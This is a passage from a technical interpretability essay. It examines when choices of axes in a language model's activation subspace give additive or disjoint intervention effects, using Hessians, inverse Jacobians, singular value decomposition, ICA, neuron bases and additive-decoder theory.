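The integral runs over the whole rectangle, and the quantity inside it is the off-diagonal entry of the Hessian. If this entry is zero throughout a box-shaped region, the interaction is zero for every rectangle inside the box. Conversely, if every rectangle has zero interaction, we can shrink one around any chosen point and divide by its area, which shows that the off-diagonal entry is zero at that point. With more than two axes, the same argument applies to each pair while the other coordinates stay at any fixed values. On a box, then, f is additive exactly when its Hessian is diagonal at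 every point. It can then be written as

f(z) = c + g₁(z₁) + … + gₖ(zₖ)

The functions g can have any curvature, since the diagonal entries are unrestricted. Lachapelle and colleagues prove the equivalence for functions defined on the whole space and for blocks of several coordinates.

The equivalence requires the conditions to hold throughout the region, because the interaction on one rectangle depends only on the average mixed derivative there. For f = z₁z₂², with z₁ going from 0 to 1 and z₂ from −1 to 1, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0. The mixed derivative is 2z₂, which is negative in one half of the rectangle and positive in the other, so it averages to zero.

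The shape of the region also matters. Suppose the region is shaped like the letter U, and f is zero everywhere except in the right arm, where it rises smoothly with height. Near each point, f depends at most on height, so the Hessian is diagonal throughout the region. But the feet and tips of the two arms are the corners of a rectangle, and f is nonzero at only one of them, so the interaction is not zero. The activations that a network produces on real text may also fill an irregular region. Hessians measured only at those activations cannot guarantee that the effects of ablations will add up, because ablations can produce combinations of coordinates that no text produces.

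A more practical problem is that networks whose only nonlinear components are ReLUs are piecewise linear. The Hessian of such a network is zero everywhere except at the creases between its flat pieces, where it does not exist. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) points out that Hessian-based methods therefore detect no interactions in these networks, so every set of axes would pass. In the worked example, the Hessian of y₂ is zero at (3, 1) and at all four of the states compared, except those on the crease x₂ = 0. The whole interaction of −1 comes from crossing that crease.

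One remedy is to smooth the network's output. *Explaining Explanations* replaces each ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth version of it, and *H-Sets* (2026) uses another smooth substitute to find interacting parts of images. *SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023) leaves the network unchanged and estimates the Hessian of the network's output averaged over Gaussian noise in the input. In all three methods, the amount of smoothing can affect the result.

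Finite differences need no smoothing because they compare the network's own outputs at four states, but the experimenter still has to choose the size of the changes. *The Hessian Penalty* (Peebles et al., 2020) uses finite differences to estimate second derivatives quickly when training image generators to have nearly diagonal Hessians, and notes that the estimate also works for piecewise linear networks. Many language models have smooth activation functions, so their Hessians need not be zero, but a claim about ablations still requires finite differences with changes as large as the ablations.

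### What an experimenter has to fix

Neither test has a definite result until the experimenter has chosen the readouts, the size of the change, the baseline and the inputs.

Whether two effects are additive depends on the scale of the readout. Suppose a model gives an answer a probability of 0.5, which is a log-odds of 0, and changing either of two axes raises the log-odds by 2. Changing both raises them by 4, so the effects on the log-odds are additive. The probability rises to 0.88 with either change alone and to 0.98 with both, so the effects on the probability have an interaction of −0.28. Mueller, Lee and colleagues measure log-odds partly for this reason. Lachapelle and colleagues note that if a function is the exponential of an additive function, its logarithm is additive. Rescaling a readout doesn't affect disjointness as long as different values remain different, because the same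 axes still change the readout.

Combining readouts, by contrast, preserves additivity, because any weighted sum of additive readouts is also additive. But it can make disjoint effects overlap, as happens if we replace y₁ and y₂ in the worked example with their sum and their difference. The original axes then have effects of (−3, −3) and (−1, +1). Whether a set of axes has disjoint effects therefore depends on the list of behaviours we choose.

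Whether an interaction appears can depend on the size of the change. If we remove a fraction t of each coordinate instead of ablating it completely, the interaction on y₂ along the turned axes is zero for t up to one half and 1 − 2t beyond that, because only larger changes reach the crease. At t = ½, both pairs of axes are therefore additive, although only the original pair has disjoint effects. Ma and colleagues saw a similar pattern in language models. They measured the share of a behaviour's variation that single-feature effects leave unexplained, and this share fell in eight of nine settings when they halved contributions instead of removing them completely.

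Comparisons between sets of axes should therefore use changes of similar strength. Otherwise, one set might look more additive only because its changes are smaller. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) recommends comparing interventions in general at similar strength, and measures strength by how much an intervention changes the model's output probabilities.

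The choice of baseline can hide the difference between the original and turned axes. Suppose ablation in the worked example uses an average activation of (2, 2) instead of zero. The change from (3, 1) to (2, 2) is (−1, +1), which lies along the second turned axis. Patching the first turned axis then does nothing, while patching the second has the whole joint effect. Each readout responds to only one axis and the separate effects sum to the joint effect, so the turned axes pass both tests. The original axes also pass, so the tests give no reason to prefer them with this baseline.

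For any activation h and source s, we can rotate the axes so that the first points along the part of s − h that lies in the subspace. The coordinates on the other axes then stay the same, so the axes pass both tests whatever the later layers compute. With zero ablation, we can do the same by pointing the first axis along the part of h that lies in the subspace. A single input therefore can't determine a set of axes. The tests are informative only when the same axes must pass on many inputs, with changes that point in different directions.

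## What the tests decide when downstream computation is linear

Suppose each readout is a weighted sum of the coordinates in the subspace, plus a constant. Write the k coordinates as a list x and the readouts as a list y, and drop the constant, which cancels out of every effect:

y = Wx

W is a table of weights with a row for each readout and a column for each coordinate. Because the computation is linear, W is also the Jacobian at every point. The last step of a language model has this form. Each token has a fixed *unembedding vector*, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the final activation (after normalisation). The difference between the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" is therefore linear in this activation. For readouts further downstream, W only approximates the effects of small steps.

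### Additive effects

Moving x by a changes the readouts by Wa, whatever the starting value of x. Moving it by a and b together changes them by W(a + b) = Wa + Wb, the sum of the separate effects. This holds for any directions of a and b, so effects are additive in every basis and the test can't be used to choose between bases.

Ma and colleagues prove the same for removing feature contributions. If the readout is linear, up to a constant, over the activations that occur in the experiment, single-feature effects explain all of its variation. The unexplained share was zero to numerical precision in their linear controls and positive in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour that they measured. An interaction is therefore evidence that the downstream computation is nonlinear, but finding no interaction is not evidence for a particular set of axes.

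### Disjoint effects and the inverse of W

Write the k axes side by side as the columns of a matrix V. A unit step along axis j changes the readouts by column j of WV, so WV is the table of effects. (Steps are safer than ablations here, because ablating a coordinate that is already zero does nothing, and the axis would pass trivially.)

Suppose there are as many readouts as axes and W is invertible, so no readout is a linear combination of the others. Then WV is also invertible, and each of its k columns has at least one nonzero entry. Disjoint effects allow at most one nonzero entry in each of the k rows, so every axis changes exactly one readout. A step v that changes only readout i, and changes it by 1, must satisfy Wv = eᵢ, where eᵢ has a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere. The only solution is column i of W⁻¹. The columns of W⁻¹ are therefore the only axes with disjoint effects, up to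 changes in order, sign and length.

For example, let y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₁ + x₂. Then

W = [[1, 0], [1, 1]] and W⁻¹ = [[1, 0], [−1, 1]]

The axes that pass the test are the columns of W⁻¹, (1, −1) and (0, 1). A step along (1, −1) raises y₁ by 1 and leaves y₂ unchanged, because the changes in x₁ and x₂ cancel. A step along (0, 1) raises only y₂. These axes meet at 135 degrees, so no perpendicular pair passes the test, and a search restricted to rotations would not find them.

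The axes are not perpendicular to each other because each one only has to be perpendicular to the other readouts' rows of W. The row for y₂ is (1, 1), so the axis for y₁ must lie along (1, −1). The rows of W are the vectors u that measure coordinates along these axes.

The dot products of the axes with one another are the entries of (W⁻¹)ᵀW⁻¹ = (WWᵀ)⁻¹. This matrix is diagonal exactly when WWᵀ is, so the axes are perpendicular exactly when the rows of W are. Each axis then points along its own readout's row. Otherwise an axis and its row can point in very different directions. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) consider more features than dimensions, with only a few active at once. Each feature has a direction that represents it, like an axis, and a vector used to read its strength, like a row of W. They add one long vector to every representing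 direction and another to every reading vector. All the representing directions then point almost the same way, but the features can still be read with small error. They also prove that the features cannot stay readable with such closely aligned directions if all the vectors have lengths close to 1.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that reading and representing directions are stored as lists of the same length, so people routinely compare them or use one as the other. In the example, the row for y₁ is (1, 0), and a step along it raises y₂ as much as y₁. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call adding a reading vector to an activation a "type mismatch" and show the side effects in Gemma-3-4B, a small open language model. They gave it a prompt ending in "what it costs US taxpayers to build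 and" and added a vector that reads whether the next verb is in the third person. With enough strength, this favoured "maintains" and "operates", but at intermediate strengths much of the probability went to the unrelated token "to". Their alternative, *dual steering*, finds the activation that reaches the desired reading with the least change to the output distribution. It moved probability directly from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates".

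An advantage of the W⁻¹ axes is that they don't depend on the coordinates we use for the activation. If we replace x by Ax for any invertible matrix A, W becomes WA⁻¹ and the axes become the columns of AW⁻¹, which are the old axes in the new coordinates. But the axes can be unstable when two readouts measure nearly the same thing. If y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₁ + 0.01x₂, the axes are (1, −100) and (0, 100), so changing one readout by 1 without changing the other takes a step about 100 units long. A linear approximation to a real network may fail over a much shorter step.

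### Fewer or more readouts than axes

When there are fewer readouts than axes, disjointness leaves some freedom in the choice of axes. For example, if y₁ = x₁ is the only readout, the axes (1, t) and (0, 1) pass for every value of t.

With more readouts than axes, there is usually no solution. Each readout's row has to be perpendicular to all but one of the k axes, which restricts the rows to k possible lines. Adding y₃ = x₂ to the example gives the rows (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), which lie along three different lines, so no pair of axes passes. The axes of a sixteen-dimensional subspace are therefore very unlikely to have disjoint effects on the logits of a whole vocabulary.

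We can instead look for the axes that change the fewest readouts. Suppose three readouts depend only on the first axis, three only on the second, and three on both in different proportions. Each axis changes six readouts. A step that mixes the two axes can leave at most one of the shared readouts unchanged, so it changes at least eight of the nine. The original axes are therefore the sparsest choice, although their effects overlap. In *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022) prove more generally that if the sets of outputs that different inputs affect are distinct enough, and the nonzero weights are random, the sparsest table of weights recovers the inputs up to order and scale.

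### The choice of readouts

Choosing axes by disjoint effects is somewhat circular when there are as many readouts as axes. The activation's coordinates along the columns of V are V⁻¹x. If V = W⁻¹, these coordinates are Wx, which are the readouts. Labelling an axis "Rome minus Paris" then only renames a number we had already decided to measure.

Different readouts would have given different axes. If we replace y by mixtures My, the axes become the columns of W⁻¹M⁻¹. For example, measuring y₂ − y₁ instead of y₂ gives the readouts x₁ and x₂, and the test selects the original axes (1, 0) and (0, 1). Every basis V has disjoint effects on some readouts, namely V⁻¹x, so the test replaces an arbitrary choice of basis for the activation with an arbitrary choice of basis for the output.

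Some outputs have natural units, but these only partly settle what to measure. A language model has a logit for each token, such as "Rome" or "Paris", and there is little reason to measure arbitrary mixtures of them instead. But adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits matter, and someone has to choose a reference token. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) uses an arbitrary one, which is harmless in its proofs, but the choice can change which axes have disjoint effects. Suppose there are two axes and three tokens, "Rome", "Paris" and "Berlin". If we measure the other logits relative to "Paris", the disjoint axes are one that raises "Rome" alone and one that raises "Berlin" alone. If we measure relative to "Berlin", the second axis raises "Paris" alone instead. Measuring all three differences treats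 the tokens equally, but then no pair of axes has disjoint effects.

Tokens are also poor units for many behaviours. Park and colleagues say that an ideal change from male to female after "He is my" would move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave the probability of "friend" unchanged. That behaviour involves many pairs of tokens, and someone has to decide which pairs to include.

The answers to tasks are a better candidate, particularly when there are many tasks. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) studies tasks whose answers depend linearly on a shared list of underlying factors. If each task's predictor may use every coordinate, any invertible mixture of the factors gives the same predictions. But if each task depends on only a few factors, its predictor needs more coordinates under most mixtures. The paper proves that a representation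 recovers the factors, up to order and scale, if it keeps all the predictors as sparse as the true ones. The proof assumes infinitely many, sufficiently varied tasks.

How far natural units answer the objection therefore depends on the number of readouts. With k independent readouts, there are always axes with disjoint effects, so finding them gives no evidence about the network. With many more than k readouts, chosen before the search, most networks would have no axes that even roughly separate the readouts. Finding such axes would then be evidence of structure, but only relative to those readouts.

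### Perpendicular effects

A weaker test requires only that different axes have perpendicular effects, where an axis's effect is the vector of changes in all the readouts after a step along it. The effects (1, 1) and (1, −1) pass this test, although both axes change both readouts. This condition alone does little to determine the axes. If W is invertible, the columns of W⁻¹Q have perpendicular effects for every rotation Q, because those effects are the columns of Q.

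Requiring the axes to be perpendicular too leads to the *singular value decomposition*. Every matrix W, with any number of readouts, has orthonormal axes v₁, …, vₖ whose effects are perpendicular to each other. The length of the effect Wvᵢ is the singular value σᵢ. The axes are the eigenvectors of WᵀW, the directions that this matrix stretches without turning, and the singular values are the square roots of the stretching factors. In the example,

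WᵀW = [[2, 1], [1, 1]]

with stretching factors 2.618 and 0.382, so the singular values are 1.618 and 0.618.

| step along | change in y₁ | change in y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| first disjoint axis, (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| second disjoint axis, (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| first singular axis, (0.85, 0.53) | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| second singular axis, (0.53, −0.85) | 0.53 | −0.32 |

The first singular axis is the direction in which a unit step moves the readouts furthest overall. Knowing this direction may be useful, but a step along either singular axis changes both readouts, so we can't label either axis with a single behaviour. Even so, two practical methods are based on perpendicular effects, orthogonal Jacobian regularisation and the Local Interaction Basis. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Interaction Basis, which is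 related to the Local Interaction Basis.

The singular axes are unique, up to order and sign, only if the singular values all differ. When two are equal, any rotation of their axes within the plane they span works equally well. When two are nearly equal, tiny errors in the matrix can rotate the axes by a large angle. For example, the singular axes of [[1.01, 0], [0, 1]] are the original coordinate axes. Changing three of its entries by 0.01 each can give [[1, 0.01], [0.01, 1]], whose singular axes are rotated by 45 degrees.

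Units also affect the singular axes. If we multiply y₂ by 10, the first singular axis turns from about 32 degrees above the horizontal to about 45, because y₂ now dominates the total effect. The disjoint axes keep their directions. Rotating the readouts among themselves changes the disjoint axes but not the singular axes. Disjointness therefore requires a list of separate behaviours, while the singular value decomposition requires relative weights for them, such as how many logits of "Rome" count as much as one logit of "mother".

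It also needs a way to measure lengths and angles among activations, which a model's outputs don't determine. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the fact that we can multiply the final activations by any invertible matrix and adjust the unembedding vectors to compensate, without changing any probability. Two models with identical outputs can therefore have different singular axes.

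Some researchers choose how to measure angles to suit the concepts. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) recounts that Park, Choe and Veitch defined a "causal inner product" that makes the directions of independently variable concepts perpendicular. They reported perpendicular directions for changes such as male to female and English to French. But Yao and colleagues cite an argument by Golechha and others that directions in high-dimensional spaces are often nearly perpendicular anyway, and that rescaling the space to equalise its variances can produce the same pattern. In the linear case with an invertible W, defining the product of a and b as (Wa)·(Wb) is enough to make the W⁻¹ axes perpendicular.

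### Linear mixtures of Gaussian sources

Statisticians have long known a similar problem in *independent component analysis* (ICA), where we observe mixtures x = As of independent sources s and try to recover the sources without knowing A, for example to separate several voices recorded by several microphones. This is impossible if the sources are Gaussian with equal variance. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* that the density of such sources depends only on distance from the origin, so rotating them doesn't change the distribution of the data. The means and covariances describe a Gaussian distribution completely, and n signals have n(n + 1)/2 variances and covariances, while A has n² entries. The shortfall is n(n − 1)/2, the number of angles in a rotation.

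Lachapelle and colleagues make this connection in their work on additive decoders, which build an image by summing parts that each depend on separate coordinates. If the decoder is linear, any invertible mixture of the coordinates can produce the same images and still be additive, so additivity cannot recover the original coordinates. If it could, it would contradict the result for Gaussian sources.

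ICA works when the sources are not Gaussian. A sum of independent variables is generally closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so ICA can look for the directions along which the data are least Gaussian. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) states that the sources are unique up to order and scale exactly when at most one of them is Gaussian. But ICA uses the distribution of the activations, so the axes it finds need not have separate effects on later layers. The sparsity condition of Zheng and colleagues is closer to disjoint effects, because it concerns which outputs each source affects, and it works even for Gaussian sources. Additivity can help only if the downstream function is nonlinear, and Lachapelle and colleagues prove that enough nonlinearity fixes the coordinates.

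## How nonlinear downstream computation fixes the axes or rules them out

When the later layers compute something nonlinear, requiring the effects of separate axis changes to be additive can restrict the choice of axes. Depending on the readouts, every rotation of the axes may meet this requirement, only one set of axes may, or none may. We can find out which by comparing the readouts' Hessians, their matrices of second derivatives.

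### Hessians that commute

Suppose the readouts are smooth and we can evaluate them anywhere in the subspace. Let H(x) be the Hessian of a readout at the point x in some orthonormal starting axes, and let the columns of Q be new orthonormal axes. In the new coordinates the Hessian is QᵀH(x)Q. A readout is additive in a set of axes exactly when its Hessian in those axes is diagonal everywhere, so the new axes have additive effects exactly when QᵀH(x)Q is diagonal for every readout and every x. Finding a single rotation Q that diagonalises all the Hessians is called *joint diagonalisation*.

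Such a rotation exists exactly when the Hessians *commute*, meaning that HG = GH for any two of them, whether they come from different readouts or from the same readout at different points. To see that commuting is necessary, suppose Q diagonalises both, so that H = QDQᵀ and G = QEQᵀ with D and E diagonal. Diagonal matrices give the same product in either order, so

HG = QDEQᵀ = QEDQᵀ = GH

For the converse, suppose all the Hessians commute. If each is a multiple of the identity matrix, every rotation works. Otherwise pick one, H, that is not. Because H is symmetric, it splits the subspace into perpendicular eigenspaces, and within each eigenspace it only multiplies vectors by a fixed number λ. Take a vector v in one of these and any other Hessian G. Then

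H(Gv) = G(Hv) = λGv

so Gv lies in the same eigenspace as v. Every Hessian therefore maps each eigenspace to itself, and we can repeat the argument inside each one. The spaces shrink with every split, so after at most k − 1 splits every Hessian is a multiple of the identity on each remaining space. Any orthonormal axes for these spaces diagonalise all the Hessians.

The axes are unique, up to order and sign, if the remaining spaces are all lines. This happens when every pair of axes has unequal diagonal entries in at least one Hessian, because a direction that mixes two axes is an eigenvector of a Hessian only if their entries in it are equal. If a pair has equal entries in every Hessian, we can rotate the two axes freely within their plane.

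Few readouts leave this freedom. For an additive readout g₁(x₁) + … + gₖ(xₖ), the diagonal entries are the second derivatives g₁″(x₁), …, gₖ″(xₖ). If g₁″(x₁) equals g₂″(x₂) for all values of x₁ and x₂, both must be the same constant c. The readout then depends on this pair only through (c/2)(x₁² + x₂²) and a linear term, whose sum forms a round bowl, perhaps tilted, or a plane if c is zero. Independent component analysis has a matching exception for two independent Gaussian sources with equal variance, because the logarithm of their joint density is also a round bowl.

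### Four small examples

| readouts | Hessians | orthonormal axes with additive effects |
|---|---|---|
| x₁² + x₂² | [[2, 0], [0, 2]] | all |
| x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ | [[12x₁², 0], [0, 12x₂²]] | only the original axes |
| x₁x₂ | [[0, 1], [1, 0]] | only the axes turned by 45 degrees |
| x₁² − x₂² and x₁x₂ | [[2, 0], [0, −2]] and [[0, 1], [1, 0]] | none |

The sum of squares curves equally in every direction, so it leaves the axes undetermined. The sum of fourth powers has a diagonal Hessian at the point (1, 0) with entries 12 and 0, and because these entries differ, they fix the axes.

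The product is the awkward case. Its Hessian has eigenvectors along (1, 1) and (1, −1), and with u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2,

x₁x₂ = (u² − v²)/2

At (3, 1) the readout is 3. Ablating x₁ alone, x₂ alone or both together changes it by −3. The single effects sum to −6, so the interaction is −3 − (−6) = 3. Ablating the sum u changes the readout by −4 and ablating the difference v changes it by +1, which adds up to the joint effect of −3. Suppose x₁ measures how clearly a text names a landmark, x₂ measures how clearly it asks for a location, and the model needs both before it answers "Rome". We would want to label x₁ and x₂, but the additivity test rejects them and selects u and v.

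Measuring the readout on a log scale reverses this result. If both coordinates are positive, log(x₁x₂) = log x₁ + log x₂, so the original axes pass and the axes turned by 45 degrees fail.

In the last example, each readout alone has additive axes, but the two sets of axes differ by 45 degrees. Multiplying the Hessians in one order gives [[0, 2], [−2, 0]] and in the other order gives its negative, so the Hessians do not commute.

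For axes to have additive effects, all k(k − 1)/2 separate off-diagonal entries of the Hessian must be zero, and a rotation has the same number of angles. A quadratic readout has one constant Hessian, which some rotation always diagonalises, so finding additive axes for a single quadratic readout is not evidence about the network. The same is true of finding disjoint axes for k independent linear readouts. A second readout, or a Hessian that changes from point to point, adds more conditions, but no angles are left to satisfy them. This count suggests that most nonlinear functions have no orthonormal axes with additive effects, and that a network that has them is unusual.

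(A piecewise linear network has no useful Hessians, but the condition still applies after we average each readout over Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction. For any readout that doesn't grow too fast, the averaged version is additive on the same axes as the original.)

### Axes at other angles

Dropping the requirement that axes be perpendicular roughly doubles the freedom, because k directions have k(k − 1) free angles instead of k(k − 1)/2. If the columns of V are the axes, the Hessian in the new coordinates is VᵀHV, and this has to be diagonal. The product x₁x₂ then has infinitely many solutions. For any nonzero a and b, write the activation as s(a, b) + t(a, −b), and

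x₁x₂ = ab(s² − t²)

When b = 0.01a, both axes lie within a degree of the original first axis, and they still pass the test. A single product therefore determines its axes only if we require them to be orthogonal.

Two readouts can be additive along slanted axes even when no perpendicular axes work for both. The Hessians of x₁² + 2x₂² and x₁x₂ don't commute, but along the axes (1, 1/√2) and (1, −1/√2), which meet at about 70 degrees, the readouts become 2s² + 2t² and (s² − t²)/√2. The pair x₁² − x₂² and x₁x₂ has no additive axes at any angle. If A and B are the two Hessians and A is invertible, any such axes must be eigenvectors of A⁻¹B, which here is a quarter-turn scaled by 1/2. A quarter-turn rotates every nonzero vector off its own line, so A⁻¹B has no real eigenvectors.

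The product of three coordinates, x₁x₂x₃, has no additive axes either. For two axes a and b, the entry aᵀH(x)b has to be zero at every x, which requires

a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ = 0, a₁b₃ + a₃b₁ = 0, a₂b₃ + a₃b₂ = 0

If a₁ were zero, these equations would make b₁ zero too. Since b could be either of the other axes, all three axes would have a zero first entry and could not span the space. The same argument applies to a₂ and a₃, so no entry of a is zero. We can therefore divide by the entries of a, and the equations then require any two of the ratios b₁/a₁, b₂/a₂ and b₃/a₃ to be negatives of each other. All three ratios must then be zero, so b is zero and cannot be an axis.

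We can still write this product as a sum of functions of one variable, but it takes four of them:

24x₁x₂x₃ = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)³ − (x₁ + x₂ − x₃)³ − (x₁ − x₂ + x₃)³ − (−x₁ + x₂ + x₃)³

Three cubes are not enough to write x₁x₂x₃. If the three combinations were independent, they would be additive axes, which we have just ruled out. If they were dependent, we could move in some direction without ever changing the sum of their cubes, but x₁x₂x₃ has no such direction. Four combinations, however, are not coordinates for a three-dimensional space, because we cannot change one while holding the other three fixed. Writing a polynomial as a sum of as few powers as possible is called the Waring problem.

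### Neurons as axes

A layer of ReLU neurons is also a sum of functions of one variable:

y = Σ wⱼ max(0, ⟨vⱼ, x⟩)

Here ⟨vⱼ, x⟩ is the dot product of the activation x with neuron j's reading vector vⱼ, and wⱼ is the neuron's weight in the readout. The effects of changing different neurons' values add up because each neuron has its own term. Whether this gives us axes for x depends on how many directions the neurons read.

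If the downstream neurons read a k-dimensional subspace along exactly k linearly independent vectors vⱼ, the numbers ⟨vⱼ, x⟩ are coordinates for the subspace. As with linear readouts, each neuron's axis is the direction in the subspace perpendicular to all the other neurons' reading vectors. A step along that axis changes only that neuron, so the effects of steps along different axes add.

If the neurons read more than k directions, there are generally no additive axes. Each neuron puts a crease in the graph of y where ⟨vⱼ, x⟩ = 0, but an additive function can have creases only where one of its k coordinates takes a fixed value. In a plane, max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) + max(0, x₁ + x₂) has creases in three directions, one more than two axes can account for. (The exceptions are creases that cancel, as in max(0, x₁) − max(0, −x₁), which is just x₁.)

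The MLP blocks of language models usually have several times more neurons than the activation they read has dimensions, so the neurons are natural axes for the block's hidden layer but not for that activation. Within the hidden layer, only the neuron axes satisfy additivity if we intervene just before the ReLU. Just after the ReLU, the next step is linear, so every set of axes satisfies additivity until the activation reaches another nonlinear step.

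Many current models use gated neurons, which compute σ(a)b, where a and b are two readings and σ is a smooth nonlinear function. Wherever σ is curved, the same algebra rules out additive axes for the pair (a, b), even slanted ones. At b = 0 the Hessian is that of a product, so the axes must have the form (p, q) and (p, −q). At other values of b, the Hessian gains a diagonal entry σ″(a)b, which forces p to be zero, so both axes lie on the same line.

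Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested whether a network's performance depends on its neuron axes. They took an image classifier with 92% accuracy, applied a random rotation to one layer just before its nonlinearity, froze the rotated layer and retrained the later layers. In a purely linear network, the next layer could learn the inverse rotation and fully restore accuracy. In this classifier, retraining could not undo the rotation, and accuracy fell significantly. When they rotated and froze the layers one after another, the loss of accuracy was similar to that from replacing the layers with random weights.

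The neuron axes matter to a particular network, but another network can do the task equally well with different ones. Brown and colleagues also matched up the neurons of separately trained networks as well as they could, and in all but the narrowest networks the matched neurons correlated less than matched neurons in two untrained networks. Making the networks wider barely changed the match, but copying and freezing just two early blocks improved it significantly.

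Brown and colleagues also write that the transformer's *residual stream*, the running total that its layers share, has no neuron-by-neuron nonlinearity. Earlier work found that transformers can learn rotation-invariant representations there, but other researchers found unusually large values in particular entries.

The 2026 evidence for neurons mostly concerns how easily people can label them. Cammarata's October essay includes a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. The audit treats each neuron's positive and negative values as separate "poles". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, it estimates that nearly 90% of poles have one main job and roughly 7% have two related jobs, while 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 Cammarata could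 interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, but now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi warns against treating 1.7% for GPT-2 XL and 90% for Qwen3-32B as a like-for-like comparison.

Consistent with this, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAEs provide, and they used neurons to trace circuits.

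None of these figures measures whether neurons have additive or disjoint effects. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose. He also argues, according to Hindustan Times, that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when active together with a neuron for socks. Correct labels for both neurons would not reveal that joint effect.

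### Finding the directions from slopes

If there are several readouts, slopes at different points can fix the axes without any second derivatives. Dreesen, Ishteva and Schoukens (2014), in *Decoupling Multivariate Polynomials Using First-Order Information*, start from polynomials that they assume have the form

fᵢ(x) = Σ wᵢⱼ gⱼ(⟨vⱼ, x⟩), summed over j = 1, …, r

Each of the r functions gⱼ depends on one combination of the coordinates. This is stricter than additivity, because every readout uses the same function gⱼ and only its weight may differ. By the chain rule, the Jacobian is

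J(x) = W D(x) Vᵀ

W is the matrix of weights, V is the matrix of reading vectors, and D(x) is the diagonal matrix of slopes gⱼ′(⟨vⱼ, x⟩), the only one of the three that depends on x.

With as many functions and readouts as coordinates, and invertible matrices, two points p and q are enough to see how this helps:

J(p)⁻¹J(q) = (Vᵀ)⁻¹ D(p)⁻¹D(q) Vᵀ

The eigenvectors of this matrix are the columns of (Vᵀ)⁻¹, which are the axes. Each eigenvalue is the ratio of one function's slopes at the two points, and the axes are unique if these ratios all differ.

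For example, let y₁ = x₁² + (x₁ + x₂)² and y₂ = x₁² − (x₁ + x₂)². The Jacobian is [[4, 2], [0, −2]] at (1, 0) and [[6, 4], [−2, −4]] at (1, 1). The inverse of the first times the second is [[1, 0], [1, 2]], with eigenvectors (1, −1) and (0, 1). A step along (1, −1) leaves x₁ + x₂ unchanged, and a step along (0, 1) leaves x₁ unchanged, so the effects of steps along the two axes add. The same axes had disjoint effects on the linear readouts x₁ and x₁ + x₂, but here a step along either axis that changes one of the squares changes both readouts.

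For more points, Dreesen and colleagues stack the Jacobians into a three-way table, indexed by readout, coordinate and point. The table is a sum of r simple tables, one for each function, and each entry of a simple table is a product of a weight, an entry of a reading vector and a slope. An ordinary two-way table can be split into such products in many ways, but a three-way table often has only one decomposition. Let H now stand for the table of slopes, with a row for each point and a column for each function. Kruskal's theorem guarantees that the decomposition is unique, up to the order and scale of the columns, if

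k_V + k_W + k_H ≥ 2r + 2

Here k_V is the *Kruskal rank* of V, the largest number k such that every set of k columns of V is linearly independent, and k_W and k_H are the Kruskal ranks of W and H.

If there are k independent reading vectors for k coordinates, and the slopes vary enough that k_H is also k, the condition becomes k_W ≥ 2, which means that no two axes may affect the readouts in the same proportions. If all the functions are linear, the slopes never change, so k_H is 1 and the condition fails. It also fails for any single readout, since k_W is then at most 1, although we saw from the Hessians that the single readout x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ fixes its axes. Kruskal's condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the decomposition does not use the fact that each slope depends only on the combination it belongs to.

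The theorem can also identify more functions than there are dimensions. With 16 coordinates, 16 readouts and enough variation in the slopes, the condition allows up to 30 functions. We could therefore identify the reading vectors of 30 neurons that act on a 16-dimensional subspace, but those vectors could not all be axes, because the subspace has only 16.

Dreesen and colleagues assume that an exact decomposition exists, but a real network will at best fit the form approximately. They find r by trying successive values until the error is nearly zero, and they warn that the numerical search can stop at a poor solution even when the right one is unique.

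### Additive decoders

Lachapelle and colleagues proved a uniqueness theorem for a harder problem, in which an unknown function, the true decoder, turns a few hidden quantities, such as the heights of two balls, into an image. We see only the images and train an encoder and a decoder to reproduce them. If the true and learned decoders are both additive, reconstruction is perfect, and the true decoder is *sufficiently nonlinear*, then each learned coordinate depends on only one of the true quantities, at least locally. For the same matching between coordinates and quantities to hold everywhere, the training data must also form one connected region, and each part of the decoder must give different outputs for different inputs. A learned coordinate need not be a multiple of the true quantity and could, for instance, be the cube of a ball's height.

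Sufficient nonlinearity is a condition on the vectors that describe the slope and curvature of the decoder's outputs. If each part of the decoder depends on one coordinate, each of the k coordinates has one slope vector and one curvature vector, and all 2k vectors must be linearly independent at every point. The decoder therefore needs at least 2k outputs, or 32 for sixteen coordinates. A linear decoder fails the condition because its curvature vectors are all zero. Any invertible mixture of the true quantities then reconstructs the images just as well.

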